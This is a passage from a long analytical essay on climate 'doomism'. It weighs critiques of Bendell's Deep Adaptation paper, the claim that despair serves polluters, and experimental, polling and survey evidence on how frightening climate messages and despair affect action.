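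Some opponents of doomism helped to spread the idea that warming becomes catastrophic at a fixed threshold. Mann and Hotez describe 1.5°C of warming as "catastrophic" and write that rapid emissions cuts this decade can still avert it. A reader who believes that 1.5°C is catastrophic, and then learns that UNEP thinks the world can no longer stay within that limit, should conclude that catastrophe is unavoidable. Mann and Hotez also criticize Hansen for saying that the world would cross the threshold. The better answer to him would have been that 1.6°C is much less harmful than 2.6°C.

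Harm rises by degrees, but not smoothly, because particular ice sheets, forests and reefs have thresholds at different temperatures. The IPCC expected 70% to 90% of warm-water coral reefs to disappear at 1.5°C and more than 99% at 2°C, so a reef scientist can accurately say that it is too late for most of them. She would be wrong to add that it is too late for the climate. Klein made a similar distinction in *Is Suzuki right that it's 'too late'?* after his ten-year-old son saw the headline about Suzuki. He told the boy it was complicated, and later wrote that wins and losses were happening at the same time.

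### The critique of "Deep Adaptation"

Nicholas, Hall and Schmidt were young scientists and members of Extinction Rebellion, which had promoted Bendell's work. They agreed with him that governments were failing and thought some form of collapse was plausible if this continued, but they denied that it was inevitable. Bendell had written that everything in his paper followed from its summary of climate science, so they focused on the two feedbacks at the centre of that summary.

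The first was Arctic sea ice, which reflects sunlight that darker water would absorb. Bendell relied on one scientist, Peter Wadhams, who expected an ice-free summer within a few years and thought it would increase the warming from carbon dioxide by half, or about 0.4°C. Nicholas and colleagues cite a review of the research that puts the effect at 0.15°C to 0.2°C, about half of which has already happened. Wadhams had also predicted ice-free summers by 2018, but the summer ice remained.

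The second was methane from the Arctic seabed and permafrost. They put these emissions at 2 to 10 million tonnes a year, compared with around 100 million from fossil fuels, so people still control most of the problem. Bendell later replied that he had never claimed large amounts were already escaping from the Arctic seabed. He had written that measurements were "consistent with" methane coming from the oceans, and possibly from frozen deposits there. His sentence was defensible if read literally, but most readers would probably have taken it as a warning that the release had begun.

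They found a more general mistake in how Bendell used the word "nonlinear". He treated evidence that some changes were nonlinear as a sign that they were out of control. But a person's height also changes nonlinearly with age, and someone who extended a baby's growth in a straight line would expect an 80-year-old to be about 100 feet tall. Bendell relied on McPherson for his most extreme scenario, in which collapse causes nuclear power stations to melt down and kill everyone.

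Nicholas and colleagues were less convincing when they argued that inevitable collapse would make protest pointless. Even if a government were certain to fall, protesters could still press it to make the collapse less deadly by storing food or cutting emissions. Bendell spoke at the opening of Extinction Rebellion's protests in April 2019 and told the crowd that they were rebelling to slow the change and reduce the harm, not because they expected to fix the climate. The critics also admitted that his paper relieved some readers instead of paralysing them, because it validated their alarm.

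Bendell released a revised edition 13 days after the critique appeared. Scoop's *Debating The Pros And Cons Of Deep Adaptation?* lists his six changes. He defined societal collapse, which the original had not, as an uneven ending of people's normal ways of getting food, shelter, security, pleasure, identity and meaning. He also said more clearly that the paper did not prove collapse to be inevitable, and the abstract now calls its inevitability "what I believe to be" the case. But the abstract still concludes that there will be a near-term collapse, so the revision presents the claim as his opinion without stating it any less confidently.

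In openDemocracy's *To criticise Deep Adaptation, start here*, Bendell accused his critics of misrepresenting him 26 times. In his best example, the critique had presented his approach as passive, although the 2018 paper called ambitious work on reducing carbon "more critical than ever". He conceded little on the science. Gavin Schmidt, who directs NASA's Goddard Institute for Space Studies, had already told him that his account of Arctic methane was "totally misleading". According to McIntosh, Bendell responded with two minor corrections and two clarifications, and withdrew none of his main points.

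The movement that grew out of the paper holds a looser view than Bendell does. Its members think collapse is "likely, inevitable or already unfolding". Only the belief that collapse is inevitable is doomism. Someone who thinks collapse is likely can still try to prevent it. Bendell's later book *Breaking Together* moves towards the view that collapse is already unfolding, since an endorsement printed in it says the argument shows that collapse is "well underway". This claim is harder to test than McPherson's because it includes no date on which it could turn out to be false.

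### Does doomism serve polluters?

Mann argues that the claim that it is too late serves delay. In his account, companies and states that sell fossil fuels gain when people stop campaigning against them, and people who believe it is too late stop campaigning. He says the sellers know this and help to spread the belief, so people who repeat it are helping the sellers, usually without realising it. His book *The New Climate War* (2021) placed "doomsayers" next to deniers and "inactivists" among the opponents of climate action (Lefroy, *A doomscrollers guide to climate hyperbole*). In *Science Under Siege* (2025), Mann and Hotez add that doomers also benefit polluters by attacking climate scientists, which divides the movement.

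The first step is easy to accept, and the second repeats the effect objection. The third is a claim about what particular companies and governments have done, which documents, payments or an analysis of social media accounts could support. Mann and Hotez write that polluters and petrostates are encouraging doomism and that "bots and trolls" have carefully nurtured the quarrel. But their examples are hostile tweets, including one from Eliot Jacobson, a self-described doomer with 75,000 followers, who wrote that he loathed Mann and the climate scientist Katharine Hayhoe. Mann and Hotez don't connect him with any company or government, and the simpler explanation is that he meant what he wrote.

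William Lamb and his colleagues, who list doomism among the arguments for delay, avoided this problem by not requiring a motive. *How 'discourses of delay' are used to slow climate action* (Lamb 2020) counts a statement if it has the purpose "or effect" of limiting action, so a sincere doomist's statement can qualify. But that requires evidence of its effect, and the researchers built their list from quotations, which show that people make an argument but not how it affects listeners. Some texts are also hard to classify. Bendell calls emissions cuts critical, which should keep him out of the "surrender" category, but he also writes that there is no "effective" response to the crisis. *Intent in climate delay discourses* (Lamb and Mattila 2025) returns to the question of motive and looks for ways to distinguish interest groups that exploit such arguments from citizens with legitimate concerns.

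The fossil fuel industry's public messages are mostly cheerful. Lamb's clearest case of deliberate delay is a set of 2017 television advertisements by the American Petroleum Institute, which combined pictures of oil and gas workers with claims about efficiency and lower emissions. In a reply to Mann at Common Dreams, the author argues that if doomism helped oil companies, the Heartland Institute, a think tank that rejects mainstream climate science, would publish McPherson. The author says the industry wants people to be optimistic instead, and cites a Chevron advertisement as proof. This is a fair point about public messages, but a company that wanted to spread despair would be unlikely to do so under its own name.

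There is some evidence that opponents of climate policy use bleak statements. In 2018 the Trump administration published an environmental assessment of its plan to freeze fuel-economy standards for cars. The administration assumed that the world would warm by about 4°C by 2100 and calculated that the freeze would add only a tiny fraction of a degree. This made one rule look pointless against a disaster that officials took for granted. They did not claim that all action was useless, and in Lamb's list their argument would fit better under "whataboutism", the argument that one's own share of emissions is too small to matter. The Western Standard, a Calgary outlet that calls Suzuki "infamous", also reported his later remark that environmentalists had "lost, big time". Neither case shows that opponents of climate policy secretly spread doomism, only that they use predictions of defeat when they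 find them.

### The replies from the accused

Bendell thinks the real communication problem is "brightsiding", or insisting on a hopeful view however bad the facts are. For example, he objects to the labels the communications firm Futerra used in a survey. It called people who think humanity cannot reduce climate change "fatalists" and those who think it can but won't "defeatists". Bendell would call them pessimists and realists. His complaint is fair for the second group, who may be making the same political forecast as Franzen, but the first group's belief is fatalistic.

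Bendell also dismisses talk of Russian disinformation behind doomism as unsubstantiated. He turns the charge of serving vested interests back on his critics, arguing that optimism suits companies that sell renewable energy, nuclear power and machines for removing carbon dioxide from the air. In *Staying Curious During Collapse*, he points out that Nicholas signed a newspaper letter as an affiliate of the UK Atomic Energy Authority in the same month as the critique. This argument has the same weakness as Mann's. An affiliation is a reason to check someone's figures, but Bendell doesn't show that this one influenced the critique, and it doesn't settle how much methane is coming from the Arctic.

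The Common Dreams essay goes further and suggests that fear of doomerism is "another distracting trope". It cites polling in which less than a third of American adults favour phasing out fossil fuels, and concludes that the country suffers from false optimism rather than resignation. The figure doesn't establish this, since people may oppose a phase-out because of its cost or because they think it would come too late. But those who say that despair is a major cause of inaction do need to provide evidence. Ross's *Are Canadians Climate Doomers?* estimated that only 11% to 12% of Canadians were doomers, even after Suzuki's interview. Greenpeace's *From frustration to action* responded to Suzuki more carefully than either side usually does, saying that he had validated many people's frustration but might push others towards apathy.

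Bendell also objects to the consequences of critics treating doomism as misinformation. He reports that fact-checkers judged Franzen's essay false and that social media companies then penalised people who shared it, over the objections of the climate scientists Wolfgang Knorr and Will Steffen. A fact-checker could properly reject the claim that 2°C is a known point of no return, but Franzen's claim that governments would fail to keep warming below that level was a prediction that nobody could have checked in 2019.

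### Bill Gates and the "doomsday view"

By 2025 people were applying this vocabulary to campaigners who did not think it was too late. That October, shortly before the United Nations climate conference in Brazil, Bill Gates, a co-founder of Microsoft and a large investor in clean energy, published a memo, "Three Tough Truths About Climate". He rejected a "doomsday view" in which climate change would soon destroy civilisation. He said this view had led much of the climate community to focus too much on near-term emissions goals, and he wanted more attention to health and farming in poor countries.

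Gates was right that mainstream science does not predict the end of civilisation, but people can support near-term emissions goals without predicting it. If each year of emissions adds to the peak temperature, early cuts reduce the harm. Several climate scientists objected to the memo, including Mann, who had spent years attacking doomism. Michael Oppenheimer of Princeton University said that Gates had set up a false choice between dealing with climate change and helping the poor, and that people who wanted to block climate policy would misuse his words.

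Mann says gloomy messages make people do too little about emissions, whereas Gates thought they made people put too much of their effort into reducing emissions. Both could be right about different audiences, but evidence for one complaint would not support the other. Donald Trump soon claimed that Gates had admitted he was completely wrong about climate change, although Gates's memo called it a serious problem that the world must solve.

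## What frightening climate messages do in experiments

Mann says that gloomy messages stop people from acting, while Wallace-Wells wrote one to make them act. Experiments can test such claims by randomly assigning people to read different texts, so that a clear difference between the groups afterwards probably comes from the text. Psychologists have run experiments like this since the 1950s, starting with subjects such as tooth decay and smoking, and have developed theories about why a fear appeal works on one reader and fails on another.

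### When fear leads to action

The best-known of these theories is the extended parallel process model, which Kim Witte, an American communication researcher, published in 1992. In her model, a person makes two judgments about a warning they receive.

She first judges the threat, which Witte divided into severity (how bad the harm would be) and susceptibility (how likely it is to happen to her). If she thinks the harm is slight or will probably miss her, she loses interest and the message has no effect. If she thinks it is both serious and likely, she becomes afraid and then judges her efficacy, meaning whether the recommended action would work (response efficacy) and whether she could carry it out (self-efficacy).

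Her response to her fear depends on her judgment of efficacy. If she thinks she can avert the harm, she tries to control the danger by following the advice. If she thinks she can't, she tries to control the fear instead, for example by avoiding the subject, deciding that the campaigners are exaggerating, or getting angry with them for frightening her. This may make her feel better, but it doesn't reduce the danger. According to Witte, people switch from controlling the danger to controlling the fear when the threat they perceive exceeds their sense of efficacy. A more frightening message produces more action up to that point and more avoidance beyond it.

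Suppose a residents' group in a hot city writes to tenants before the council votes on a plan to insulate rented flats and replace their gas heating. The group could describe the threat mildly, saying that summers will get somewhat warmer, or gravely, saying that heatwaves like last July's, which killed 40 people in the city, could come every other year by 2050, and that top-floor flats are the most dangerous. With either description, it could also enclose a form to send to the council and mention that 300 such forms won a similar vote in the next town. This gives four possible letters, and Witte's model predicts a different response to each.

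| | No action suggested | Form enclosed, with evidence that forms work |
|---|---|---|
| Mild threat | Tenants see no problem and throw the letter away. | Tenants could easily help but see little reason to. A few send the form. |
| Grave threat | Tenants are frightened and have nothing to do about it. Many decide that the group is exaggerating, or stop reading about heatwaves. | Tenants are frightened and can see a way to reduce the danger. This letter brings in the most forms. |

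None of these letters is doomist. The grave letter without a form doesn't say whether acting would help, but a tenant who already knows about the vote can still decide to write to the council. A doomist letter would tell her that no vote can make any difference now, which would contradict her existing sense of efficacy. An experiment that only leaves out the advice therefore tests a milder message than doomism.

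The model may also explain why climate change is a harder subject for fear appeals than smoking. A smoker who quits lowers his own risk of disease whatever other smokers do, but someone who stops flying doesn't noticeably change the climate she will live in. She has to expect many others to act too before she can believe that her action works. The tenants in the example are an exception, because insulation would also protect them from heat directly.

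### Fear appeals on other subjects

*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined the results of 127 articles, covering 248 samples and 27,372 participants. In each experiment, one group received a more frightening message than the other, which in some cases received no message. On average, the frightened groups moved further in the direction the message recommended, a small but clear effect of 0.29 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.35). If scores follow a bell curve, the average member of a frightened group scored higher than about 61% of the comparison group, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

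They also found that, on average, a fear appeal doesn't backfire when it lacks an assurance of efficacy, meaning a statement that people can act successfully. The effect was 0.43 with that assurance and 0.21 without it, so the assurance makes a fear appeal stronger, as Witte's model implies. Their data include an unusually clear example, a 2009 experiment by Wong and Cappella on messages to smokers. The threat had almost no effect (−0.01) when the message about efficacy was weak and a large one (0.81) when it was strong.

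Dolores Albarracín, one of the authors, said of frightening messages in the University of Illinois' *There is something to fear* (2015) that there are "no identifiable circumstances under which they backfire". This is true of the categories that she and her colleagues compared, but not of every experiment. In a 1966 study by Leventhal and Watts, for example, the effect among 52 smokers was −1.57, meaning that the frightened group was much less likely to do what the message asked. Small groups produce some extreme results by chance, but Albarracín's team attributed about 85% of the variation to real differences between the experiments, and the factors the team tested explained only part of it. Some audiences may well respond badly for reasons the team did not identify.

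Apocalyptic climate messages mostly stress how severe the harm will be. In experiments, messages that stressed only severity changed attitudes and intentions, but their effect on behaviour was uncertain, with a confidence interval from −0.08 to 0.42. For messages that also stressed the reader's personal risk, the interval for behaviour was 0.24 to 0.63. Describing the end of civilisation may therefore change people's behaviour less than describing a danger they personally face.

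Making a frightening message still more frightening didn't seem to help either. Tannenbaum and colleagues could compare high with moderate fear in 21 samples, and the average difference was −0.05. They concluded that extra fear neither helps nor does harm. But the confidence interval ran from −0.34 to 0.24, so their data are also compatible with extreme messages doing noticeably worse than moderate ones.

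Only 13 of the 248 samples came from experiments about the environment or society. Their average effect was 0.24, close to the general figure, but with a wide interval, from 0.02 to 0.45. The data also include a 2001 experiment in which Meijnders and colleagues frightened people about the greenhouse effect and then gave them strong or weak arguments for energy-saving light bulbs. Fear made the strong arguments more persuasive (0.47) and the weak ones, if anything, less so (−0.27). Each comparison had only 54 people, so the result is tentative. But it counts against Holthaus's claim that frightened people stop thinking logically, because the frightened participants seem to have noticed which arguments were good.

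### Early climate studies

Critics of alarming climate messages have often cited "Fear Won't Do It", a 2009 paper by Saffron O'Neill and Sophie Nicholson-Cole. The two researchers showed people in Britain pictures and other symbols of climate change and asked how these made them feel. Dramatic images, such as those of drought and famine, made climate change seem important but left people feeling unable to do anything about it. Pictures of everyday measures made people feel more capable but did less to convince them that climate change mattered. O'Neill and Nicholson-Cole concluded that fear attracts attention but seldom leads to personal engagement. They relied mainly on interviews, group discussions and ratings, so they learned how people described their reactions but not what those people did afterwards. Their results still suggest that much climate imagery combines high threat with low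 efficacy, the combination Witte warned about.

"Apocalypse Soon?", published by Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer in 2011, reports randomised experiments on this question. Many people believe the world is basically just. A disaster that will kill innocent children contradicts this belief, so Feinberg and Willer expected such people to doubt the disaster in order to protect the belief. In the first experiment, 97 students read one of two articles that opened with the same facts about global warming, then described either devastating consequences or possible solutions. Students with a strong belief in a just world became more sceptical about global warming after the dire article, while the article about solutions reduced scepticism. In the second experiment, 45 people did a word exercise that encouraged them to think of the world as either just or unjust, and then watched a frightening video.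 Those encouraged to think of the world as just were more sceptical afterwards and less willing to reduce their own emissions.

These experiments are evidence that frightening messages can backfire, although the evidence comes from very few people. Those who reacted badly came to doubt that the planet is warming, rather than to believe that it is too late to stop it. In Witte's model, denial is one way people control fear. The risk of causing denial would be a good reason to avoid dire messages, but it is not the reason Mann usually gives, because the doomers who worry him accept that the danger is real.

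Hopeful messages can also discourage people. Matthew Hornsey and Kelly Fielding (2016) gave more than 400 Americans an optimistic, a pessimistic or a neutral account of progress in cutting carbon emissions. Readers of the optimistic account felt less at risk and less distressed than readers of the pessimistic one, and as a result they were less motivated to act on climate change. They didn't gain the stronger sense of efficacy that supporters of hopeful messages would expect. This is consistent with Feinberg and Willer, whose hopeful message described solutions and so gave readers reason to think that action can work. News that emissions are under control gives them a reason to leave the problem to others.

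In 2021 Joshua Ettinger and colleagues compared hopeful and gloomy online videos about climate change. The videos affected how viewers felt, but the researchers found no clear difference in how serious a risk viewers thought climate change was or how willing they were to act. One experiment can easily miss differences of the size that Tannenbaum and colleagues found on other subjects. Hopeful messages can also differ a lot from one another, as can frightening ones, so an experiment with one of each can't settle much about either kind.

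### The 63-country tournament

Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, compared eleven exercises in one experiment, which they called a tournament. Behavioural scientists had proposed the exercises and rated them beforehand. The team analysed responses from 59,440 people in 63 countries, each randomly assigned to one of the exercises or to a comparison group that read a passage from *Great Expectations*. The groups averaged nearly 5,000 people, about fifty times as many as took part in Feinberg and Willer's first experiment.

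The researchers measured four things afterwards. Participants rated, from 0 to 100, their belief in four statements about climate change and their support for nine climate policies, such as higher carbon taxes. They said whether they would share a social media post about how eating less meat and dairy reduces emissions. Finally, they could do a tedious task to get trees planted. Each page showed 60 numbers, and participants had to find those with an even first digit and an odd second digit. The researchers paid for one tree for each page completed, up to eight.

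One exercise tried to induce negative emotions with what the researchers called "doom and gloom" messaging. Participants read that climate change was happening much faster than scientists had thought, and that anyone who worried mainly about polar bears, glaciers and rising seas was "barely scratching the surface of what terrors are possible". Those words and several lines around them closely follow the opening of Wallace-Wells's "The Uninhabitable Earth", so the tournament is probably the nearest thing to a randomised test of the article that Mann and Holthaus criticized in 2017. The passage that the researchers printed describes terrible dangers but does not say that it is too late.

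The gloomy text increased people's willingness to share the post by 12.1% (94% credible interval 9.8% to 14.6%), more than any other exercise. Belief rose most, by 2.3%, after an exercise that described recent disasters in the participant's part of the world and asked how climate change would affect their family and community. Policy support rose most, by 2.6%, when people wrote a letter to a child who would read it as an adult in 2055. On average, the gloomy text did not lower either belief or policy support.

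The exercise about local disasters was frightening too. It described widespread harm and asked participants to imagine being affected that day, so it stressed susceptibility more than the gloomy text did. Another exercise warned of up to 6.5°C of warming by 2100, with "super hurricanes" and severe food shortages, before asking people to write themselves a letter from the year 2030. Several exercises therefore presented a threat, but they differed in how personal they made it and in what they gave participants to think about next, so the tournament wasn't a simple comparison of fear with hope.

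Vlasceanu and colleagues found a large effect on sharing, but sharing was the easiest thing they measured. They asked people whether they were willing to share a post, and they left out the third of participants who don't use social media. The post itself called eating less meat and dairy "an easy way to fight" climate change. In Witte's terms, the gloomy text supplied the threat and the post supplied an action that seemed simple and effective. The effect may have depended on this combination.

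### Fewer trees

Participants who read the gloomy text completed fewer pages of the tree-planting task than the comparison group. The researchers suggest that this could be learned helplessness, in which people stop trying because the problem seems too big for them to affect. This result is the best evidence in these experiments that gloom reduces action that takes effort.

But no exercise increased tree planting, and about half of them reduced it. These included the letter to a future adult, in which people describe their own efforts to protect the planet, and a cheerful appeal to work together with fellow citizens. Neither is gloomy, but all the exercises that reduced tree planting took a long time. People who sign up for a survey of about 15 minutes have limited patience, and several minutes of reading and writing may have left them with less of it for picking out numbers.

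To look into this, the researchers adjusted for how long each exercise took. Five exercises then appeared to increase tree planting, but some of the negative effects remained. They described this analysis as exploratory, so it suggests that time explains some of the pattern but doesn't show how much. They also considered whether people who had supported a policy or agreed to share a post felt they had done enough. The results don't favour that explanation, because in every group the people who were more willing to share also planted more trees.

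Even if the gloomy text itself caused the drop, people may have planted fewer trees without giving up on the climate. Someone who has just read that the danger is far greater than she thought may reasonably decide that eight trees won't help much. She might then join a campaign or do nothing, and the experiment couldn't show which because tree planting was the only effortful action it offered.

### People who doubted climate change

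The effect of the gloomy text also depended on what people already believed. It reduced support for climate policy among those with low to moderate belief in climate change, up to about 65 on the 100-point scale. This resembles Feinberg and Willer's finding, although these researchers didn't measure belief in a just world. But the text made even sceptics more willing to share the post, so a communicator who measured only sharing or only policy support would have misjudged its effect on them.

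This result is tentative. Average belief was 85.7, so few participants had strong doubts. The researchers also didn't ask people what they believed before the exercises, but estimated it by subtracting the estimated effect of the exercise from each person's later answer. Asking about belief first would give a more reliable result.

If the result holds, campaigners who want to win over sceptics should avoid gloomy messages. The result gives less support to the effect objection, which is about people who would otherwise have acted, because most sceptics would not have campaigned for climate policy anyway.

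The researchers also report a linked study in which academics and members of the public tried to predict how the exercises would affect Americans. The academics predicted the effects on belief and policy support better than the public did, but neither group accurately predicted the effects on tree planting. Both Mann and his critics are more confident about how readers will behave after a frightening article than these results warrant.

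### Whether the fear itself makes people act

A frightening text both informs and scares people, and either effect could change what they do. In *Experimental Tests of an Affective Pathway to Pro-Environmental Intentions* (2026), researchers in Salzburg and Dortmund asked whether the bad feeling itself makes people more willing to act. They first combined eight experiments with more than 800 participants, most of them students. Some participants read about harmful effects of climate change, such as projections of sea-level rise, while most of the others read neutral facts, such as how much of the Earth's surface is water. Reading about climate change made people feel worse but didn't change their intentions to save energy, recycle or choose less environmentally harmful holidays.

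A comparison with that many people has about a four-in-five chance of detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations, and a better chance of detecting the average effect of 0.29 that Tannenbaum and colleagues found. Any effect of the climate information on intentions was therefore probably smaller than that of a typical fear appeal. One reason could be that the participants read lists of facts with no advice about what to do.

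In a further experiment, the researchers tried to change the feeling directly. They showed 135 people a three-minute film clip about either climate change or nature. They asked some viewers to reflect on what the film meant for their own lives, and others to watch without emotion and concentrate on things like colour and sound. Viewers who reflected felt worse than those who didn't, but they were no more willing to act. Two weeks later, 54 people reported what they had done since, and the researchers again found no difference. The experiment was large enough to detect a medium-sized effect but would probably have missed a small one.

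The same experiment shows why a correlation between distress and action can mislead. Viewers who felt worse also had stronger intentions to protect the environment, so a survey of the same people might have suggested that distress leads to action. But when the researchers increased the distress, intentions didn't rise with it. Perhaps people who care more about the environment both feel worse and intend to do more. Surveys of people who already despair about the climate have the same problem, because they can't separate the effects of despair from the effects of whatever else those people have in common.

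The researchers concluded that negative feelings neither help nor harm constructive engagement with climate change. They found no sign that frightening information lowers people's intentions to act. These findings fit poorly with both the view that fear paralyses people and the assumption that frightened readers will act. But the researchers mostly measured household habits, which may be harder to change than willingness to vote for a policy or go to a protest.

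In a second tournament, with about 31,000 Americans, Danielle Goldwert, Madalina Vlasceanu and colleagues tested 17 messages meant to increase public, political and financial advocacy for climate action, which is closer to the kind of action Mann has in mind. The most consistently effective message was that collective action works and that taking part feels good. It raised advocacy by up to 10 percentage points. This supports Witte's emphasis on efficacy, and it suggests that messages can have larger effects on advocacy than the first tournament found for policy support. But it doesn't show that campaigners should leave out the threat. The residents' group in the example could tell tenants both that heatwaves may kill them and that their forms are likely to win the vote.

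### The effect objection after these experiments

The effect objection begins with the claim that catastrophic messages make people think it is too late. Neither the first tournament nor the Salzburg experiments included a direct question about this. Tournament participants rated the statement that action is "necessary to avoid a global catastrophe", but someone could agree with that and still think the chance had passed. O'Neill and Nicholson-Cole found that dramatic images made people feel powerless. That is closer to thinking it is too late, but a person can feel powerless and still believe that governments could solve the problem. Feinberg and Willer found that dire messages made some people doubt the danger, which is almost the opposite of doomism.

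These studies therefore provide little evidence that describing a catastrophe makes people believe it is unavoidable. Messages that say it is too late more plausibly have that effect, since some readers will presumably believe them.

The experiments are more informative about whether alarm prevents more action than it creates. If a message makes some people give up and others start acting, the average difference between the groups reflects the net effect, even if researchers don't know who did which. Fear appeals in general have a positive net effect. The gloomy text in the tournament clearly increased sharing and clearly didn't reduce policy support. The net effect on the intentions measured in Salzburg was about zero. Only tree planting went down, perhaps partly because participants were short of time. Holthaus's claim that trying to scare people usually backfires doesn't fit these results,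 but they also give little reason to expect that a frightening article will lead to much action that takes effort.

An average gives every participant the same weight, so it can hide the losses that worry Mann most. If ten organisers of local climate groups had resigned after reading the gloomy text and 600 other people had shared a post, the text would have counted as a success in the tournament. Testing Mann's claim would require recruiting enough committed campaigners to measure how they react.

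Committed campaigners have also been reading such articles for years, whereas the tournament's exercises were meant to take no more than about five minutes. In about four in five of the samples that Tannenbaum and colleagues collected, researchers measured outcomes within a day of the message. Samples measured more than two weeks later showed effects at least as large on average, so the influence of a fear appeal doesn't necessarily fade quickly.

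Repetition may be a bigger problem. The data include three older experiments that varied how many times people saw a frightening message, and in all three the results were worse after more exposures. In Kirscht and Haefner's, the effect was 0.22 after one exposure, 0.06 after two and −0.10 after three. Each of those figures comes from only about 30 people, so the decline could easily be chance. To test for a similar decline with climate messages, researchers would have to give some campaigners a steady supply of gloomy articles for months, then count how many in each group were still campaigning.

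## Whether people who despair about the climate stop acting

*I have no future* argues that doomism is dangerous because it "produces a state of despair that undermines action". Experiments with frightening messages can't test this well, since a few minutes' reading is unlikely to put anyone into lasting despair. Researchers have therefore surveyed people who already despair, and in one case followed them for six months. Their findings matter more if more people think it is too late, and pollsters have measured that belief in several ways.

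### How many people think it is too late

In December 2025 YouGov asked 1,126 American citizens which of several views about climate change was closest to their own. Only 9% chose the view that it is already too late to avoid the worst effects. Another 40% thought the world could still avoid them, but only with drastic changes in what people are doing, and 17% thought continuing the current steps would be enough. Another 9%, the same share as chose "too late", thought the world would avoid the worst effects without taking any steps at all.

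The same people gave much gloomier answers to other questions, so doomism can look common or rare depending on which question a journalist cites. A quarter thought it very or somewhat likely that climate change would cause human extinction, and 47% expected to see catastrophic impacts in their lifetime. Since only 9% thought it was too late to avoid the worst effects, at least 16% must have considered extinction likely without saying it was too late. They may believe that the world could prevent extinction but probably won't. Or they may not have taken the extinction question very seriously, as only 16% of all respondents expected climate change to do them personally a large amount of harm in the next 50 years.

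YouGov's 9% probably includes people who aren't fatalists, since someone who thinks it is too late to avoid the worst effects may still think the rest worth avoiding, as Jonathan Franzen does. In the 2025 Canadian survey, Ross used a stricter definition, counting as doomers those who believed that climate action no longer matters. Between 11% and 12% of the 1,431 respondents met it, slightly more than in YouGov's poll, although a stricter definition would be expected to produce a lower figure. The two countries may differ, but a gap of two or three points is also within the polls' margins of error.

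Questions about feelings produce much larger numbers. In the YouGov poll, 23% said that concern about climate change caused them distress such as anxiety or grief. *Climate Change in the American Mind* (2026), from the Yale Program on Climate Change Communication and George Mason University, reports that 66% of 1,068 adults surveyed that April were at least somewhat worried about global warming, including 29% who were very worried. Nguyen's *In Defence of Despair about Climate Breakdown* cites a 2021 survey of 10,000 children and young people in ten countries, 44% of whom reported despair. Quoting such figures as evidence of fatalism would overstate it several times over.

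Even small changes in a question's wording can make polls hard to compare. YouGov asked about distress in May and December 2025 in slightly different words, and the share of Republicans who reported it fell from 17% to 9%. Some of that fall was probably real, because the share of Republicans who expected serious damage to the global economy also fell, from 48% to 29%. But the new wording makes it hard to know how much of the fall in distress was real.

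### Believing that everyone else has given up

Ross also asked Canadians what share of their compatriots were doomers. They guessed 42%, about 30 points too high. People who spend a lot of time online do meet more doomers, since up to 37% of Canadians who used the social network Bluesky described themselves that way. About 18% of respondents remembered the headline about David Suzuki's "too late" interview. Of those who had come across it, 54% discussed it with people around them, most often with frustration, helplessness and anxiety.

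Few people hear much that would correct this impression. In the Yale and George Mason survey, 69% of Americans said they rarely or never discuss global warming with family and friends, and only 17% said they hear people they know talk about it at least once a month. If Canadians are similar, most must judge others' views from headlines and social media. People also tend to overestimate the size of small groups, which may explain part of the gap.

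Overestimating the number of fatalists could lose the climate movement more campaigners than fatalism does. In an imaginary town of 1,000 people with the Canadian percentages, 120 people are fatalists, but the other 880 think there are 420. Suppose that one person in five would campaign if nothing put them off. The town would then have 200 campaigners, 24 of them fatalists and 176 not. If every fatalist quits, the town loses 24 campaigners. If one in ten of the others quits because she thinks too few people are left to win, it loses about 18 more, and if one in four quits, it loses 44 more. The two losses are equal when about one in seven of the others quits.

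The comparison changes if fatalists come mainly from the people who care most, as Michael Mann fears. If they would otherwise have campaigned at twice the usual rate, the town loses 48 campaigners when they quit, and more than one in four of the others would have to drop out to match that loss.

Ross's figures don't show that anyone quits for this reason, and a person who thinks others have given up may decide to do more herself. But a campaigner has good reason to care how many others will join in. Critics who warn that doomism is spreading may also make it seem more common than it is. They could start to correct the overestimate by telling people the real figure, which is easier than arguing a fatalist out of her belief.

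### Despair among people who want change

Lucy Bird, who earned her doctorate in psychology at Flinders University in Australia, has led much of the research on despair and activism. She studies "political despair", which people feel when they want a social change and see the present situation as both unjust and unchangeable. People who see it as unjust but changeable are more likely to feel anger. Bird developed the idea partly by asking supporters of climate action and of racial equality why they despaired, as *No Matter What We Do, Nothing Is Enough* (2025) describes. She recruited people who already reported some despair, so their answers are better evidence of what despair is like than of how common it is.

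In her doctoral thesis, *We despair*, Bird (2023) predicted that despairing people would do less conventional campaigning, such as signing petitions, voting and marching peacefully. She thought they would be readier for radical action, meaning illegal or violent protest, because they would feel they had nothing to lose. She had some grounds for expecting less conventional campaigning. Psychologists in the 1980s had found that people who despaired over the threat of nuclear war were less interested in taking part in mainstream politics. In a 2018 study of people who supported refugees, distress about the refugees' plight predicted fewer online interactions with other supporters, which in turn reduced action on the refugees' behalf.

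*'We despair'* (Bird, Thomas and Wenzel, 2024) tested the prediction in three surveys with a total of 866 participants, two about racial inequality in the United States and one about climate change in Australia. Participants who felt more despair were more inclined to radical action, as Bird had expected. But in all three surveys they were also more inclined to conventional action, even after the researchers controlled for anger. They reported more stress and burnout, and less optimism about their own futures.

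Bird's first survey had 158 American participants and took place around the Black Lives Matter protests of June 2020. Despair had a correlation of 0.56 with recent conventional action, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Bird also asked participants whether they agreed with statements that racial inequality would never change, whatever its opponents did. If the effect objection applied to fatalism about race as well as the climate, one would expect fatalists to have done less. But agreement with these statements had a correlation of 0.43 with recent conventional action, so fatalists had on average done more.

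These correlations are probably too high. Nearly a quarter of the answers to two questions about having attended violent or confrontational protests were "yes", which looks like a lot even for that summer. Some participants may have agreed with whatever they read, which would raise every correlation in the survey.

Bird and colleagues also recruited only people who said they supported the cause. A supporter who had stopped going to meetings could still take part, and would have counted as evidence that despair reduces action. But a person who once cared about the climate, despaired, and then decided that it was no longer her problem would probably not have qualified. The correlations also can't show whether despair or action came first. People who campaign hard learn how little governments are doing, and that could cause despair.

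### Following the same people over time

Suppose Ana and Ben answer a survey in February, May and August. Ana scores 6 out of 7 for despair each time and goes to four protests in each period. Ben scores 2 each time and goes to none. The person with more despair protests more, but we can't tell how a change in despair would affect protesting, because neither person's despair changed. Ana may despair more and protest more because she cares more about the climate. Now suppose Ana's despair rises to 7 in May. If despair discourages action, she should go to fewer protests than usual between May and August, regardless of what Ben does.

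Researchers can apply this reasoning to hundreds of people at once with a random-intercept cross-lagged panel model. They first separate each person's usual level of despair and action from her ups and downs, which removes lasting differences like the one between Ana and Ben. Then they use the ups and downs in one survey to predict those in the next:

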